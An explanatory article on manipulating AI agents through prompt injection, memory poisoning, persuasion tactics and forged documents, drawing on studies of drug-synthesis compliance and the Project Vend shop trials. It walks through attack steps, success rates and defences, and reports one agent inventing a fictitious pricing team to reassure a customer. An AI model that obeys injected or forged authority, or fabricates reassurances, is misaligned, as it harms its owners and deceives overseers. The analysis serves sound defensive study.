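# Manipulating an AI system with gifts of memory data, documents, favours or money

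## How an AI agent stores information, and what a gift to it can do

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it do things such as send mail, run code, order goods and pay bills. Many agents also keep notes from one conversation to the next. An agent acts on what people tell it and on what it has stored, so a person can try to influence it by giving it a customer list, a contract, a set of rules, a useful favour or an offer of money. Most such gifts are what they appear to be, but some contain a false entry or a hidden instruction, and some may make the agent more likely to agree to a later request that it would otherwise refuse.

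The *owner* of an agent is the person entitled to direct it. A *non-owner* is anyone else who can reach it, whether by writing to its inbox or publishing a page that it later opens. An agent has much less evidence for telling the two apart than human staff, who can usually rely on a face, a voice or a signature.

### One stretch of text

A language model produces each output from its *context*, which is all the text in front of it at that point. Halfway through a task, an agent's context may hold the developer's standing instructions, the owner's request, three emails, a web page, some notes from last month and the model's own reasoning so far. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the context as a single continuous stream, which the surrounding software divides with tags that mark each part as system instruction, user message, tool output and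 so on. The tags also indicate authority, so a system instruction outranks a user message, and the model should use text from a tool as information but not follow it as a command.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar ranking, in which every instruction has an authority level. Authority here means what a text may make an agent do, regardless of whether the text is true. An owner's order to cancel a delivery has authority even if the owner is mistaken about the weather, whereas a stranger's accurate weather report has no authority to make the agent cancel it.

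Nothing in a text proves who wrote it, and models do not reliably use tags to identify its source. Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers on models' internal activations, using identical passages inside different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the tags' effects. When they ran the classifiers on text whose style conflicted with its tag, the classifications matched the style. Text that sounded like a user's message was classified as one, even under a tag that marked it as outside material. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion about the text's source to 70% where they measured the most.

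Some older technologies had a related weakness that has largely been fixed. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the telephone network once carried voices and control signals on the same channel, so a caller's whistle could act as a command. In the 1980s a new standard moved the commands to a separate channel. Databases have a comparable fix, which keeps a visitor's input from running as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that language models will get one. David C points out that a database engine handles data and instructions differently, while a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far.

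*Prompt injection* exploits this. It is text from an outside source that a model obeys as if it came from someone entitled to give instructions. In David C's example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the system to approve it.

### Notes that outlast the conversation

When a session ends, the model loses its context. *Persistent memory* is text that software saves outside the model and puts back into the context in later sessions. It changes what the model reads but not the model itself. According to Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026), this lets an agent follow a user's preferences and build up knowledge of its field. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) sort the contents of memory into facts, records of past actions and their outcomes, and procedures for repeating a task. They regard procedures as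 the most consequential target for an attacker, because a stored procedure governs what the agent does rather than merely informing it.

A note can enter an agent's memory in several ways. Someone may tell the agent to remember something. The model may have a standing policy of saving whatever seems relevant. The software may condense a long conversation when space runs out, or the agent may turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. In all but the first case, the model selects much of what is saved without an explicit request.

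Agents also differ in how they retrieve saved notes. Dash and colleagues compared Hermes, which loads its saved memory into the system instructions at the start of every session, with OpenClaw, which looks things up only when the model calls a search tool. Where the memory is loaded matters because of the ranking described above. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by the software security non-profit OWASP, describes how Cisco researchers planted hostile text in the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, through a routine software installation. That memory was part of the system instructions, so the planted text had high rank. Anthropic removed user memories from the system instructions in version 2.1.50.

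### One record, three steps

In an invented case, a small theatre uses an agent to order materials and pay suppliers. A stranger emails the agent a list of forty local suppliers as a courtesy. Thirty-nine entries are correct, but the other gives the wrong bank account for a timber merchant that the theatre already uses.

In the write stage, at the end of the session, the memory software goes over what the agent has read. It may save the whole list, one line about the timber merchant, or nothing, because the agent's main task that day was hiring lights. It seldom copies word for word. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes memory software that summarises, filters and rewrites, so that only part of a text may survive, in altered form. Suppose the theatre's agent saves a note that the merchant has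 a new account, but the note leaves out the stranger's name. The note has then lost its *provenance*, the record of who or what a piece of information came from and how it reached the agent. Dash and colleagues find no robust mechanism for tracking provenance in current systems. Microsoft recommends storing provenance with every memory.

**Retrieval.** Three weeks later the owner asks the agent to pay for some timber. A search ranks the stored notes, often by similarity of meaning, sometimes by shared keywords or by date, and puts the best few into the context. The false note gets in only if it ranks among them, which is less likely when memory holds many other notes. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested this by following one planted text through five memory systems. One system, Letta, retrieved the planted text in 55.7% of later tasks when its memory had started empty,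 and in 7.9% when it already held about fifty sessions of ordinary conversation.

**Action.** The agent now has the note in its context and a bill to pay. It may pay the new account, or it may find the old account on the merchant's latest invoice and ask the owner which is right. Zang and colleagues count an attack as complete only if the agent's answers, plans, recommendations or tool use observably shift towards the attacker's aim.

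All three steps have to go the attacker's way, so the chance of harm is a product:

P(harm) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(acted on, if written and retrieved)

With chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, the result is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27. A defender can lower it substantially by reducing just one of the three chances. If better ranking cuts the second from 0.5 to 0.1, the result falls to 0.054, even though the false note still gets into memory nine times in ten.

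Each term must be conditional on the step before it, because one step alters the material for the next. When Zang and colleagues placed attack texts directly into a memory store, searches returned them 93.1% of the time, compared with 77.9% after the memory software had processed the same texts. Multiplying a writing rate by the higher number would therefore overstate the danger.

The 0.27 also covers only one later payment, but the note stays in memory. If each payment were an independent draw, the chance of at least one wrong payment in five would be 0.9 × (1 − 0.7⁵), or about 0.75. (The 0.7 is the chance that a given payment goes right even with the note in memory, 1 − 0.5 × 0.6.) Real failures cluster more than that. In one set of Yang and colleagues' tests with Letta, the agent followed the planted text in 15.3% of later tasks but in only 16.7% of runs, because a few runs went wrong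 repeatedly and the rest not at all.

### What a "success rate" counts

Researchers publish rates for single steps and for the whole chain, and they use different names for them. The figures below from Dash and colleagues are for Hermes when it was fed false statements of fact with no instruction attached. Those from Yang and colleagues are for a memory system called Graphiti, attacked with text that the researchers had not tuned to it.

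| Study | Name of the rate | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | Attack success rate | Test cases in which the false text got into memory | 64.5% |
| Dash and colleagues | Retrieval success rate | Of those cases, the ones in which later behaviour followed the text | 42.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | Insertion success rate | Runs in which memory held the text, or part of it, after the first session | 98.4% |
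| Yang and colleagues | Attack success rate | Runs in which the agent obeyed in the session where it first read the text | 23.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | Retrieval success rate | Later tasks in which the text came back into the context | 33.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | Later-task reach | Later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted | 7.8% |

"Attack success rate" thus means a successful write in one study and immediate obedience in the other. Neither measures the chance of later harm. For Hermes, that chance is 0.645 × 0.421, or about 27%. For OpenClaw, on the same kind of false fact, it is 0.083 × 0.059, or about 0.5%. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap comes from how the agents are built. Dash and colleagues attribute it to how freely each agent writes and reloads its notes. The results might differ with other models.

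The rate for a single step of an attack can be misleading. Graphiti stored hostile text 98% of the time, but the text came back in only a third of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in 23% of those, or about 8% of all later tasks. (The retrieval rate already includes tasks that followed a failed write, so the calculation leaves out the 98%.) Tuning the attack to the memory system raised Graphiti's overall rate only to 9.3%, but raised Letta's from 15.3% to 46.3%. All these rates come from tests in which somebody is attacking, so they don't measure how often attacks happen in ordinary use.

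### Prompt injection and memory poisoning

*Memory poisoning* means getting false or hostile text into an agent's persistent memory so that it affects later behaviour. It differs from ordinary prompt injection in how long it lasts. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji of the security company Conscia explains that the effect of an injection typically disappears when the conversation ends, while an agent may act on a planted memory weeks later, in a conversation that the attacker has no part in. Dash and colleagues add that injected text must be in the context each time it is to work, whereas a poisoned memory needs only one successful write. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that passes off the forwarding of invoices to an outside address as the user's preference. An agent with memory may leak every invoice from then on, where one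 without memory may leak only one.

The delay also helps the attacker because, as Microsoft observes, a poisoned memory takes effect outside its original context, where people are less on their guard and investigators find it harder to trace the cause.

The categories overlap. A hidden line that tells an agent to remember something is a prompt injection, and if the agent complies, the result is a poisoned memory. But the theatre's false bank account is just a wrong fact in a list of correct ones. It contains no instruction, so software that looks for hidden commands has little to detect. Dash and colleagues tested four injection detectors on memory-poisoning texts. The best caught 84% of the texts that had tell-tale signs such as explicit commands, and 42.5% of those that read like ordinary facts, past examples or work procedures.

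### Two ways a gift can work

The stranger's list does damage through its contents. Without its fortieth entry, it would be harmless, even helpful. The agent's owner can intervene at any of the three steps, for instance by barring strangers' text from memory, labelling each note with its source, or having the agent check account numbers against an invoice before it pays.

Now suppose that all forty entries are correct, and that the stranger writes again the next day to ask for the private telephone numbers of the cast. Inspecting the list would reveal no problem. If the gift has any effect, it is to make the second request more likely to succeed. This tactic is familiar among people and relies on *reciprocity*, the norm that a benefit received should be returned. Models learn from human writing and might reproduce the pattern, but experiments are needed to show whether favours change their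 behaviour. They have to put the same request to the same model with and without the gift beforehand, and compare how often the model grants it. Offers of money need the same test.

Memory matters less here. If the gift and the request come in the same conversation, both are already in the context. If they come days apart, the agent must save a note of the favour and later retrieve it, as with any other record.

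A patient giver could combine the methods, sending accurate records for a month and a false one in the fifth week. People would say the giver had won the agent's trust, a useful word for how readily an agent saves, repeats or acts on what a source supplies without checking it. The word implies nothing about feelings. A month of accurate records also doesn't establish what the giver wants, since honest and dishonest people can both supply true information.

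### What it costs to refuse

An agent that accepted nothing from outsiders would be safe from manipulation through gifts, but it would be nearly useless because it needs information from other people, such as customers' new addresses, suppliers' price lists and colleagues' notes on how a job works. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) assumes that hostile messages to an agent are rare and measures the drawbacks of memory defences when no attack is present.

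One of the four defences he tested was a filter on retrieval. Each time a question brought back stored notes, a model judged each note separately and dropped those it found untrustworthy. It saw neither the question nor the conversation that the note came from. Over five long conversations with nothing planted in them, the filter dropped 2.2% of the notes it judged, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one note. In a sample of 50 dropped notes, only two contained anything suspicious, and 26 were relevant to the question. The agent's accuracy showed no detectable loss (the estimate was a gain of 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to +3.8), partly because many of the dropped notes were not needed for the answer. But a test of this size could easily miss a loss of one or two points.

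Other filters visibly disrupt an agent's ordinary work. Bhowmik cites AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, in which a detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5% when no attack was under way.

False alarms are hard to avoid because attacks are rare. Suppose one gift in a thousand is hostile, and a filter stops 90% of hostile gifts and 2% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 gifts, it stops 90 of the 100 hostile ones and 1,998 honest ones, so about 96% of the gifts it stops come from people who meant well.

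## Favours and offers of payment: does a gift make a model more compliant?

A research group at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School ran two studies with the psychologist Robert Cialdini on whether reciprocity works on language models. Cialdini's book *Influence* describes reciprocity as one of seven principles of persuasion. The group found that models granted a forbidden request somewhat more often when the user claimed to have put more effort into a favour. It did not directly compare a favour with no favour, and its other results do not settle whether a gift makes a model more compliant.

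### The 2026 experiment

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (PNAS, May 2026), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Every conversation ended with a request for help making a regulated substance, which such models are supposed to refuse.

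The researchers used six substances: an anabolic steroid, an opioid, a stimulant, a barbiturate, a benzodiazepine and a chemical used to make other drugs. They first tested every candidate and chose from those for which models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. For each principle, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that left the principle out. Three models, six substances, seven principles and two prompt versions made 252 combinations, and the researchers ran 500 conversations for each, or 126,000 in total.

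Another model graded each reply as a refusal, partial compliance (some of the chemistry, without key details such as quantities) or full compliance. Its grades correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters (1 would be perfect agreement). According to Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, the human raters checked 70 conversations, and the study's overall rates count both partial and full compliance, so part of an increase may consist of incomplete answers.

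Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. The table shows the results for each principle, with the researchers' published example.

| Principle | Difference between the two prompts in the published example | Control | Persuasive | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous scientist asks, instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% | 10 |
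| Commitment | The model has already answered an easier, related request | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Liking | The user praises the model's explanations | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | The user wrote out some notes by hand, instead of photographing them | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | The system is about to restart | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | Other students commonly ask the same thing | 57% | 76% | 19 |
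| Unity | A sister asks, instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% | 22 |

Compliance increased in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The commitment principle accounts for about a third of the overall effect. Without it, average compliance would have risen from about 34% to 46%.

### A smaller favour and a larger one

In the published example of reciprocity, the user gives the model instructions for making a related compound and then asks about the regulated one. The user claims to have written the instructions out by hand in the persuasive version and to have photographed them in the control version. Both versions include the gift and differ only in how much work the user claims to have done, so the rise in compliance from 24% to 31% measures the effect of that claim.

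Dolan describes reciprocity as offering a helpful act first, and the control prompts as having no persuasive language. Together, these descriptions suggest that the study compares a gift with no gift.

The group's earlier study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), used the same design to test GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model without a reasoning step. The researchers asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a regulated anaesthetic. In both versions of the reciprocity conversation, the user offered the model an answer to the question of life's meaning, reminded it of this help and asked for a favour in return. The user claimed to have spent "little time" on the answer in the control version and "all of my time" in the persuasive one. Compliance rose from 12.2% to 22.5% for the insult and from 85.4% to 92.3% for the drug.

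The 2025 paper states this design explicitly, predicting more compliance after a large favour than after a smaller one. The group's online summary of the 2026 work gives one reciprocity example, for the steroid, and the prompts for the other five substances may differ.

The 2026 study had 9,000 conversations on each side, so chance would shift its 7-point difference by only about 1.3 points either way (treating the conversations as independent). The effect is therefore real for these prompts, though other wordings might produce a larger or smaller one. It also takes very little effort to produce. Among people, a handwritten letter is some evidence of goodwill because it takes time to write. A model reading typed text has no such evidence, and a user can claim any amount of work without doing it.

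### The same request without a gift

Other parts of the two studies allow a rough version of the missing comparison. In the published examples, the control prompt for commitment is the request alone. The next table compares its compliance rates with those for the two sizes of favour.

| Models and request | No favour | Smaller favour | Larger favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, insult (2025) | 18.8% | 12.2% | 22.5% |
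| GPT-4o mini, lidocaine (2025) | 0.7% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| Three newer models, six substances (2026) | 47% | 24% | 31% |

The results differ between models. Compared with no favour, GPT-4o mini insulted the user slightly less often after a small favour and slightly more often after a large one. The newer models complied most often when the user gave them nothing. Perhaps a set of drug-making notes makes the user's purpose more obvious, so the model is more likely to refuse the request that follows. The figures are not enough to confirm this, because the prompts also differ in other ways.

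A different control prompt in the same study casts doubt on the enormous effect that the favour seems to have had for lidocaine. GPT-4o mini complied in 99.9% of conversations with this prompt, though it contained no gift. The user remarked on how impressive humans are, asked for a favour and introduced the request as a chemistry question. Calling it chemistry was not enough by itself, since the model complied in only 4.7% of conversations with another control prompt that did the same. In that prompt, the user claimed that an acquaintance with no knowledge of AI had promised the model's help.

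Compliance with the insult request also depends on wording. It ranged from 2.1% to 90.4% across the seven control prompts, none of which was meant to be persuasive. Because wording can change compliance this much, comparing prompts written for different purposes cannot isolate the effect of a favour.

A proper test would compare the model's responses to the request alone, after a gift, after unrelated text of similar length, and after a gift that the user claims took great effort. The gift should also be unrelated to the request. In the 2026 example, the gift is chemical information close to what the user wants, which might make the model more or less likely to comply for reasons other than returning a favour.

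### Asking for a favour instead of doing one

With commitment, the user asks the model for a small favour instead of offering one, then asks for something it would normally refuse. Psychologists call this tactic the foot in the door. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o mini called the user a jerk in 18.8% of conversations when asked directly, and in all 1,000 conversations in which it had first called them a bozo. When the request was for how to synthesise lidocaine, asking a harmless chemistry question first raised compliance from 0.7% to 100%.

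The 2026 examples for commitment and reciprocity involve the same related compound. The model writes instructions for it on request in the commitment example, whereas the user supplies them in the reciprocity example. Both conversations therefore contain such instructions before the user makes the real request, yet the models complied in 83% of conversations under commitment and 31% under reciprocity. If the prompts for the other substances follow the same pattern, compliance depends heavily on who wrote the earlier text. A plausible explanation is that a model tends to continue a conversation as it began, so it is more likely to answer a question after it has already answered a similar one.

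In the theatre example, a stranger who wants the cast's private telephone numbers might be more likely to succeed by first asking the agent for the box office number than by sending it a list of suppliers. This is a guess, because the experiments tested insults and chemistry questions in chat conversations. None of them involved an agent whose owner's interests conflicted with the user's, or a favour the agent had to remember between sessions.

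One possible defence is to have a separate model judge each request without seeing the earlier conversation, so that neither the gift nor the earlier answer would influence its judgement. But this would miss some dangerous requests. A stranger can ask what time an actor finishes, then where the stage door is, and neither question looks alarming by itself.

### How far the figures apply

Meincke and colleagues warn against using the 2026 results to rank the principles, because the size of each effect varied substantially with how they worded the principle. The same caution applies to the comparison between commitment and reciprocity above. In 2025 they also calibrated the prompts separately for each principle, to keep compliance away from 0% and 100%.

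An average can also hide large differences between models and requests. Unity raised compliance by 22 points overall, but Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online publication, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with the steroid request in 6% of conversations when a stranger asked and 66% when the prompt introduced the same person as "your sister". A false claim about who is asking can evidently affect compliance far more than a claim about how much work went into a gift.

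The choice of requests also affects the results. Persuasion cannot raise a compliance rate that is already 100%, and it may not change one that is firmly at 0%. Meincke and colleagues saw both in a 2025 pilot with GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o mini. Of 49 combinations of principle and request, 12 had full compliance under the control prompt and 10 had none under either prompt. Across the other 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. The 2026 study chose substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused, so its 16-point increase applies to borderline requests and is little evidence about requests that a model refuses practically every time.

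The researchers told Dolan that newer models often detected simple tactics, so they had to refine their prompts to make the tactics less conspicuous, for example by mentioning a scheduled restart in a long list of dull technical details. A crude version of the same tactic would probably work less well.

The 2025 study found much larger effects overall. Across 28,000 conversations, GPT-4o mini complied with 33.3% of control prompts and 72.0% of persuasive ones. In 70,000 conversations with other insults and drugs, compliance rose by an average of 28 percentage points. The increase in 2026 was only 16 points. This suggests that newer models are harder to persuade, as Knowledge at Wharton concludes, but the requests, prompts and scoring also changed, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from better resistance.

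The effect of reciprocity did not decline in the same way. Claiming a larger favour rather than a smaller one raised compliance by 6.9 percentage points for lidocaine in 2025 and by about 7 points for the six substances in 2026. But the older model's compliance had less room to rise, because it was already 85.4% after the smaller favour.

### Why a favour might matter to a model

A favour can change a model's output without the model feeling indebted. Meincke and colleagues say they do not know exactly why persuasion works, but they think training is the most plausible explanation. Models learn from human writing, in which people return favours, defer to experts and keep their commitments. When someone in a text does a favour and then asks for one, the other person probably agrees more often than not. Developers then train the model further on human ratings, and raters tend to reward polite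 and cooperative replies. Both stages could make a model more likely to agree after a favour.

The explanation fits the results, but the experiments don't test it. Researchers could test it by comparing the same model before and after training on human ratings, or by changing how often favours lead to agreement in the training text.

Two of the researchers, Lennart Meincke and Dan Shapiro, offer some indirect support in Dolan's article. They found that a model was more likely to do something when told that a survey of people favoured it, but that a survey of AI systems had no effect. We would expect this if models had learned from descriptions of human behaviour. The older results fit that explanation less well. In 2025, GPT-4o mini gave the lidocaine instructions in 1.0% of conversations when told that 8% of other language models had complied with such requests, and in 17.5% when told that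 92% had.

Persuasion still worked on models that reasoned before answering. Meincke and colleagues infer that the susceptibility comes from patterns absorbed in training and lies below the level of explicit reasoning. This goes somewhat further than their evidence, because all three models had reasoning switched on and the reported comparisons are between prompts. Testing the same models with reasoning switched off would show whether reasoning reduces the effect.

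In some conversations, the models identified the tactic in their written reasoning. After receiving praise, one wrote, "The user is trying to butter me up". Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that when models detect a tactic, "compliance rates plummet". So a favour may make a model more likely to agree if it treats the favour as ordinary courtesy, and less likely if it identifies the favour as an attempt at influence. An average increase of 7 points could combine a larger increase in some conversations with a decrease in others. Defenders might instruct an agent to consider why a favour has arrived just before a request, although these studies did not test such an instruction.

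### Offers of money

The published prompts from the two studies contain no offer of payment, and the reciprocity results are weak evidence about bribes. A favour normally comes before the request, and the giver cannot take it back if the model refuses, whereas a bribe is often a promise that depends on the model agreeing. A promise can influence a person who expects to receive the money, but a model in an ordinary chat has no account to receive it and cannot check later whether anyone paid. If such an offer did raise compliance, the more likely reason would be that offers of payment often precede agreement in human writing.

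The purpose of the payment also matters. Some users promise a model a tip in the hope of a better answer. An experiment could measure whether tips help the model get more questions right, but it would not show whether money can persuade the model to do something it would otherwise refuse. Offering compensation for honest disclosure is different again, because the person making the offer wants the model to reveal something rather than to break a rule.

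Agents that buy and sell raise a further problem because the payment can go to their owner. Suppose a supplier offers the theatre 20% off timber in exchange for the cast's telephone numbers. The agent's job includes finding good prices, so even with no tendency to return favours, it might accept because it gives that instruction too much weight. The owner would presumably want it to refuse, or at least to ask first.

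An experiment to separate these possibilities would have to vary who receives the money, how much is offered and whether payment comes before or after the request. It would also need a control prompt that mentions the same sum without offering it, and a way to tell whether the model treated the offer as genuine. With a real agent, the most useful measure would be its tool use, because a model can refuse a bribe in its reply and still send the telephone numbers.

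## Forged documents given to an AI shopkeeper

Unlike the Wharton experiments, Project Vend put a model in charge of a real shop with real money. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, had an agent based on Claude sell snacks and novelties to Anthropic's staff. Customers soon talked it into giving discounts and free goods. In a later trial at the Wall Street Journal, a reporter used forged company papers to strip the agent's manager of its powers.

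### The first shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes the first phase. The shop was a small refrigerator in the San Francisco office, with some baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 for about a month, from 13 March to 17 April 2025 according to the business magazine Inc.

Andon Labs had already tried the idea in a simulation, *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which a model managed a vending machine by email and web search while a second agent stocked it and collected the cash. The office shop was meant to test whether the results would hold with real customers.

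Under its standing instructions, Claudius had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Its emails went only to Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and posed as the wholesaler. A month of business would not fit in the model's context, so Claudius kept notes, including its balance and expected cash flow.

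The shop lost money. Customers cajoled Claudius into issuing many discount codes, and many other customers then used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted them. It also gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube, a heavy metal block that one employee had requested as a joke before others asked for them too. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. The losses were partly due to bad trading, since Claudius often quoted prices without looking up the cost. It also failed to take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold online for $15.

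The price cuts after the fact work much like an appeal to fairness, because once one customer has a discount, the next can cite it and ask for the same. One discount can then spread through the office. Claudius also offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

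The same customers tried to order sensitive items and get instructions for making harmful substances, and Claudius refused. But it agreed to requests that a shopkeeper is allowed to grant, such as price cuts. Anthropic suspects that Claudius was too willing to grant these requests because it was trained as a helpful assistant.

### An investor and a chairman

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes attempts to trick the agents at every site, usually several a day. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs regularly helped them.

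The most expensive mistake began during a "happy hour", when an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 was selling everything for $1 and offered one customer $50 of store credit at that price. A second customer, called Ben in the report, then made what looked like an offer of help, proposing to put in $1,000 as capital to grow the business. The agent first offered him $1,000 of credit in return, then raised the amount to $50,000 when Ben told it to do the sum correctly. It also let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. After $13 of other orders, by the agent's own figures, he had $48,987 left to spend, though he had put in no cash.

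At a customer's request, the agent had been adding a trust score to its messages, and it gave Ben ten out of ten. His offer of capital may have made the agent more compliant, but the correction to its arithmetic or the happy hour already under way could also have done so. It is unclear whether the offer had any effect, because nobody ran the same conversation without it.

Agents also acted on claims of money or standing. A customer who pretended to have a $1 million budget got one agent to draft an email to MIT about licensing algorithms, but a human reviewer stopped the email. Another agent set up its own board of directors and made a trusted customer chairman.

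An appeal to fairness did not win a discount. A member of Andon Labs' staff told an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that its prices seemed to favour the host company's employees, and asked who made sure the pricing was fair. The agent reassured him by describing a pricing team and, when pressed, named its four members, none of whom existed.

Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal was an effective remedy. When someone asked during the happy hour whether the offer was affordable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance. It reported goods costing about $493,345 against $40 of revenue, and eventually cancelled the orders. This remedy relies on a well-meaning person being in the conversation at the right time. It also works because the agent readily goes along with the latest message, the same tendency that caused the trouble.

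### The shop gets a manager

Anthropic published a second *Project Vend* report in December 2025. The researchers kept changing the system over several months, so there was no clear boundary between the phases. They replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, added a second machine in San Francisco, and opened shops in New York and London. Claudius gained a customer database, a web browser, reminders and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. It could also send payment links to collect money before ordering, but it still had to check with a human before making a purchase. The researchers added no special defences against manipulation.

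Trading improved, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

The researchers also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently. Claudius then gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. But Seymour Cash approved about 89% of the requests for leniency, and the shop gave three times as many refunds and twice as many store credits as before. A discount gives up only part of an item's price, while a refund or credit gives up all of it, so the fall in discounts overstates how strict the shop had become. Anthropic concludes that the business may have started making money despite its manager.

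Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to sign. A staff member had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Requiring Claudius to look up the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product worked better. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but these were more realistic. Better instructions also reduced the unwise discounts. A third agent, which handled only custom merchandise, did well too, partly because the division of work was clear. Some of the improvement came from Anthropic's staff, who the company says had begun to tire of asking for deals.

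Claudius remained easy to mislead about who was in charge. During a vote on a name for the manager, one employee claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested. Claudius accepted the claim without evidence. The same employee then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive. The project's overseers had to restore Cash as chief executive.

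### The newsroom trial

Anthropic then lent the system to the Wall Street Journal, whose reporters tested the set-ups from both phases. Joanna Stern, the newspaper's technology columnist, led the trial and discussed it and the money it lost on WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025). The details below come from Wilkins's retelling of the newspaper's account, *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*.

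The trial lasted three weeks. Claudius started with $1,000 and instructions to make a profit. At first a human approved its orders, but later it could place orders of up to $80 without approval. It initially resisted odd requests and said it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions.

Claudius's resistance weakened after the organisers opened the Slack channel to about 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, exchanged about 140 messages with it and persuaded it to hold a two-hour "economic experiment" in which everything was free. Another journalist then told it that charging for goods broke company policy, and prices stayed at zero. Claudius later ordered wine, a live fish and the PlayStation.

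Seymour Cash stopped the giveaway. Long responded with forged papers, supposedly from the company's board, that suspended Cash's power to make decisions and temporarily stopped all for-profit sales. Cash objected, then gave in, and Claudius made everything free again. The business finished about $1,000 in debt.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, still called the trial "enormous progress". He expects a model like Claudius to make its owner a lot of money one day.

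### One forged paper, step by step

Long's papers purported to change who may give the agent orders, unlike the false bank account in the theatre example. An agent that accepts such papers may then treat the rest of their contents as instructions.

The agents had several ways to test what the papers claimed.

| Claim | What the agent could check | What it would have found |
|---|---|---|
| A board has power over the shop | Its standing instructions, or a question to Andon Labs | No such decision by the people running the shop |
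| The board has suspended the manager | A message to Andon Labs that the agent itself starts | The same |
| The shop must stop trading for profit | Its standing instructions | An order to make a profit |
| The person delivering the papers is a neutral messenger | The earlier conversation on Slack | The reporter who had argued for free goods |

The second column assumes that the newsroom agents could contact Andon Labs, as the office agents could. One office agent had asked for guidance during the happy hour, when its finances looked alarming. The newsroom agents should have been at least as cautious about an order to suspend the manager and stop charging.

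The papers conflicted with the agent's standing instructions, which should have prompted it to check them. The conflict doesn't prove forgery, because real boards do reverse policies, and the reporter's earlier messages show only that she wanted free goods. The agent could have settled the matter by asking Andon Labs, as long as it used contact details it already had and not any printed on the papers.

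A simpler safeguard does not require the agent to detect a forgery. Claudius could have treated any document from a customer as information only, however official it looked, and accepted a change of management only from Andon Labs. Even a genuine board decision would then have had to come through the operators. The shop's software could enforce the same rule by requiring approval from an operator's account to replace the manager or set every price to zero.

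Cash helped at first because its job, unlike Claudius's, was to watch revenue, and it cancelled a promotion that brought in none. In its own deployments, Andon Labs had run a shop with a manager for months without seeing the agents below it overrule or sidestep a decision. In the newsroom, however, a customer challenged the manager with forged documents to claim a higher rank.

Cash added little protection against the forged papers. It apparently had no better information than Claudius about whether the board existed, and in Anthropic's version of the system it ran on the same model. Suppose a forged paper deceives each agent 30% of the time. If the two agents judge it independently, it deceives both 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If they always make the same mistakes, it deceives both 30% of the time. A supervisor that could contact the operators directly would probably have helped more than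 one with a higher title.

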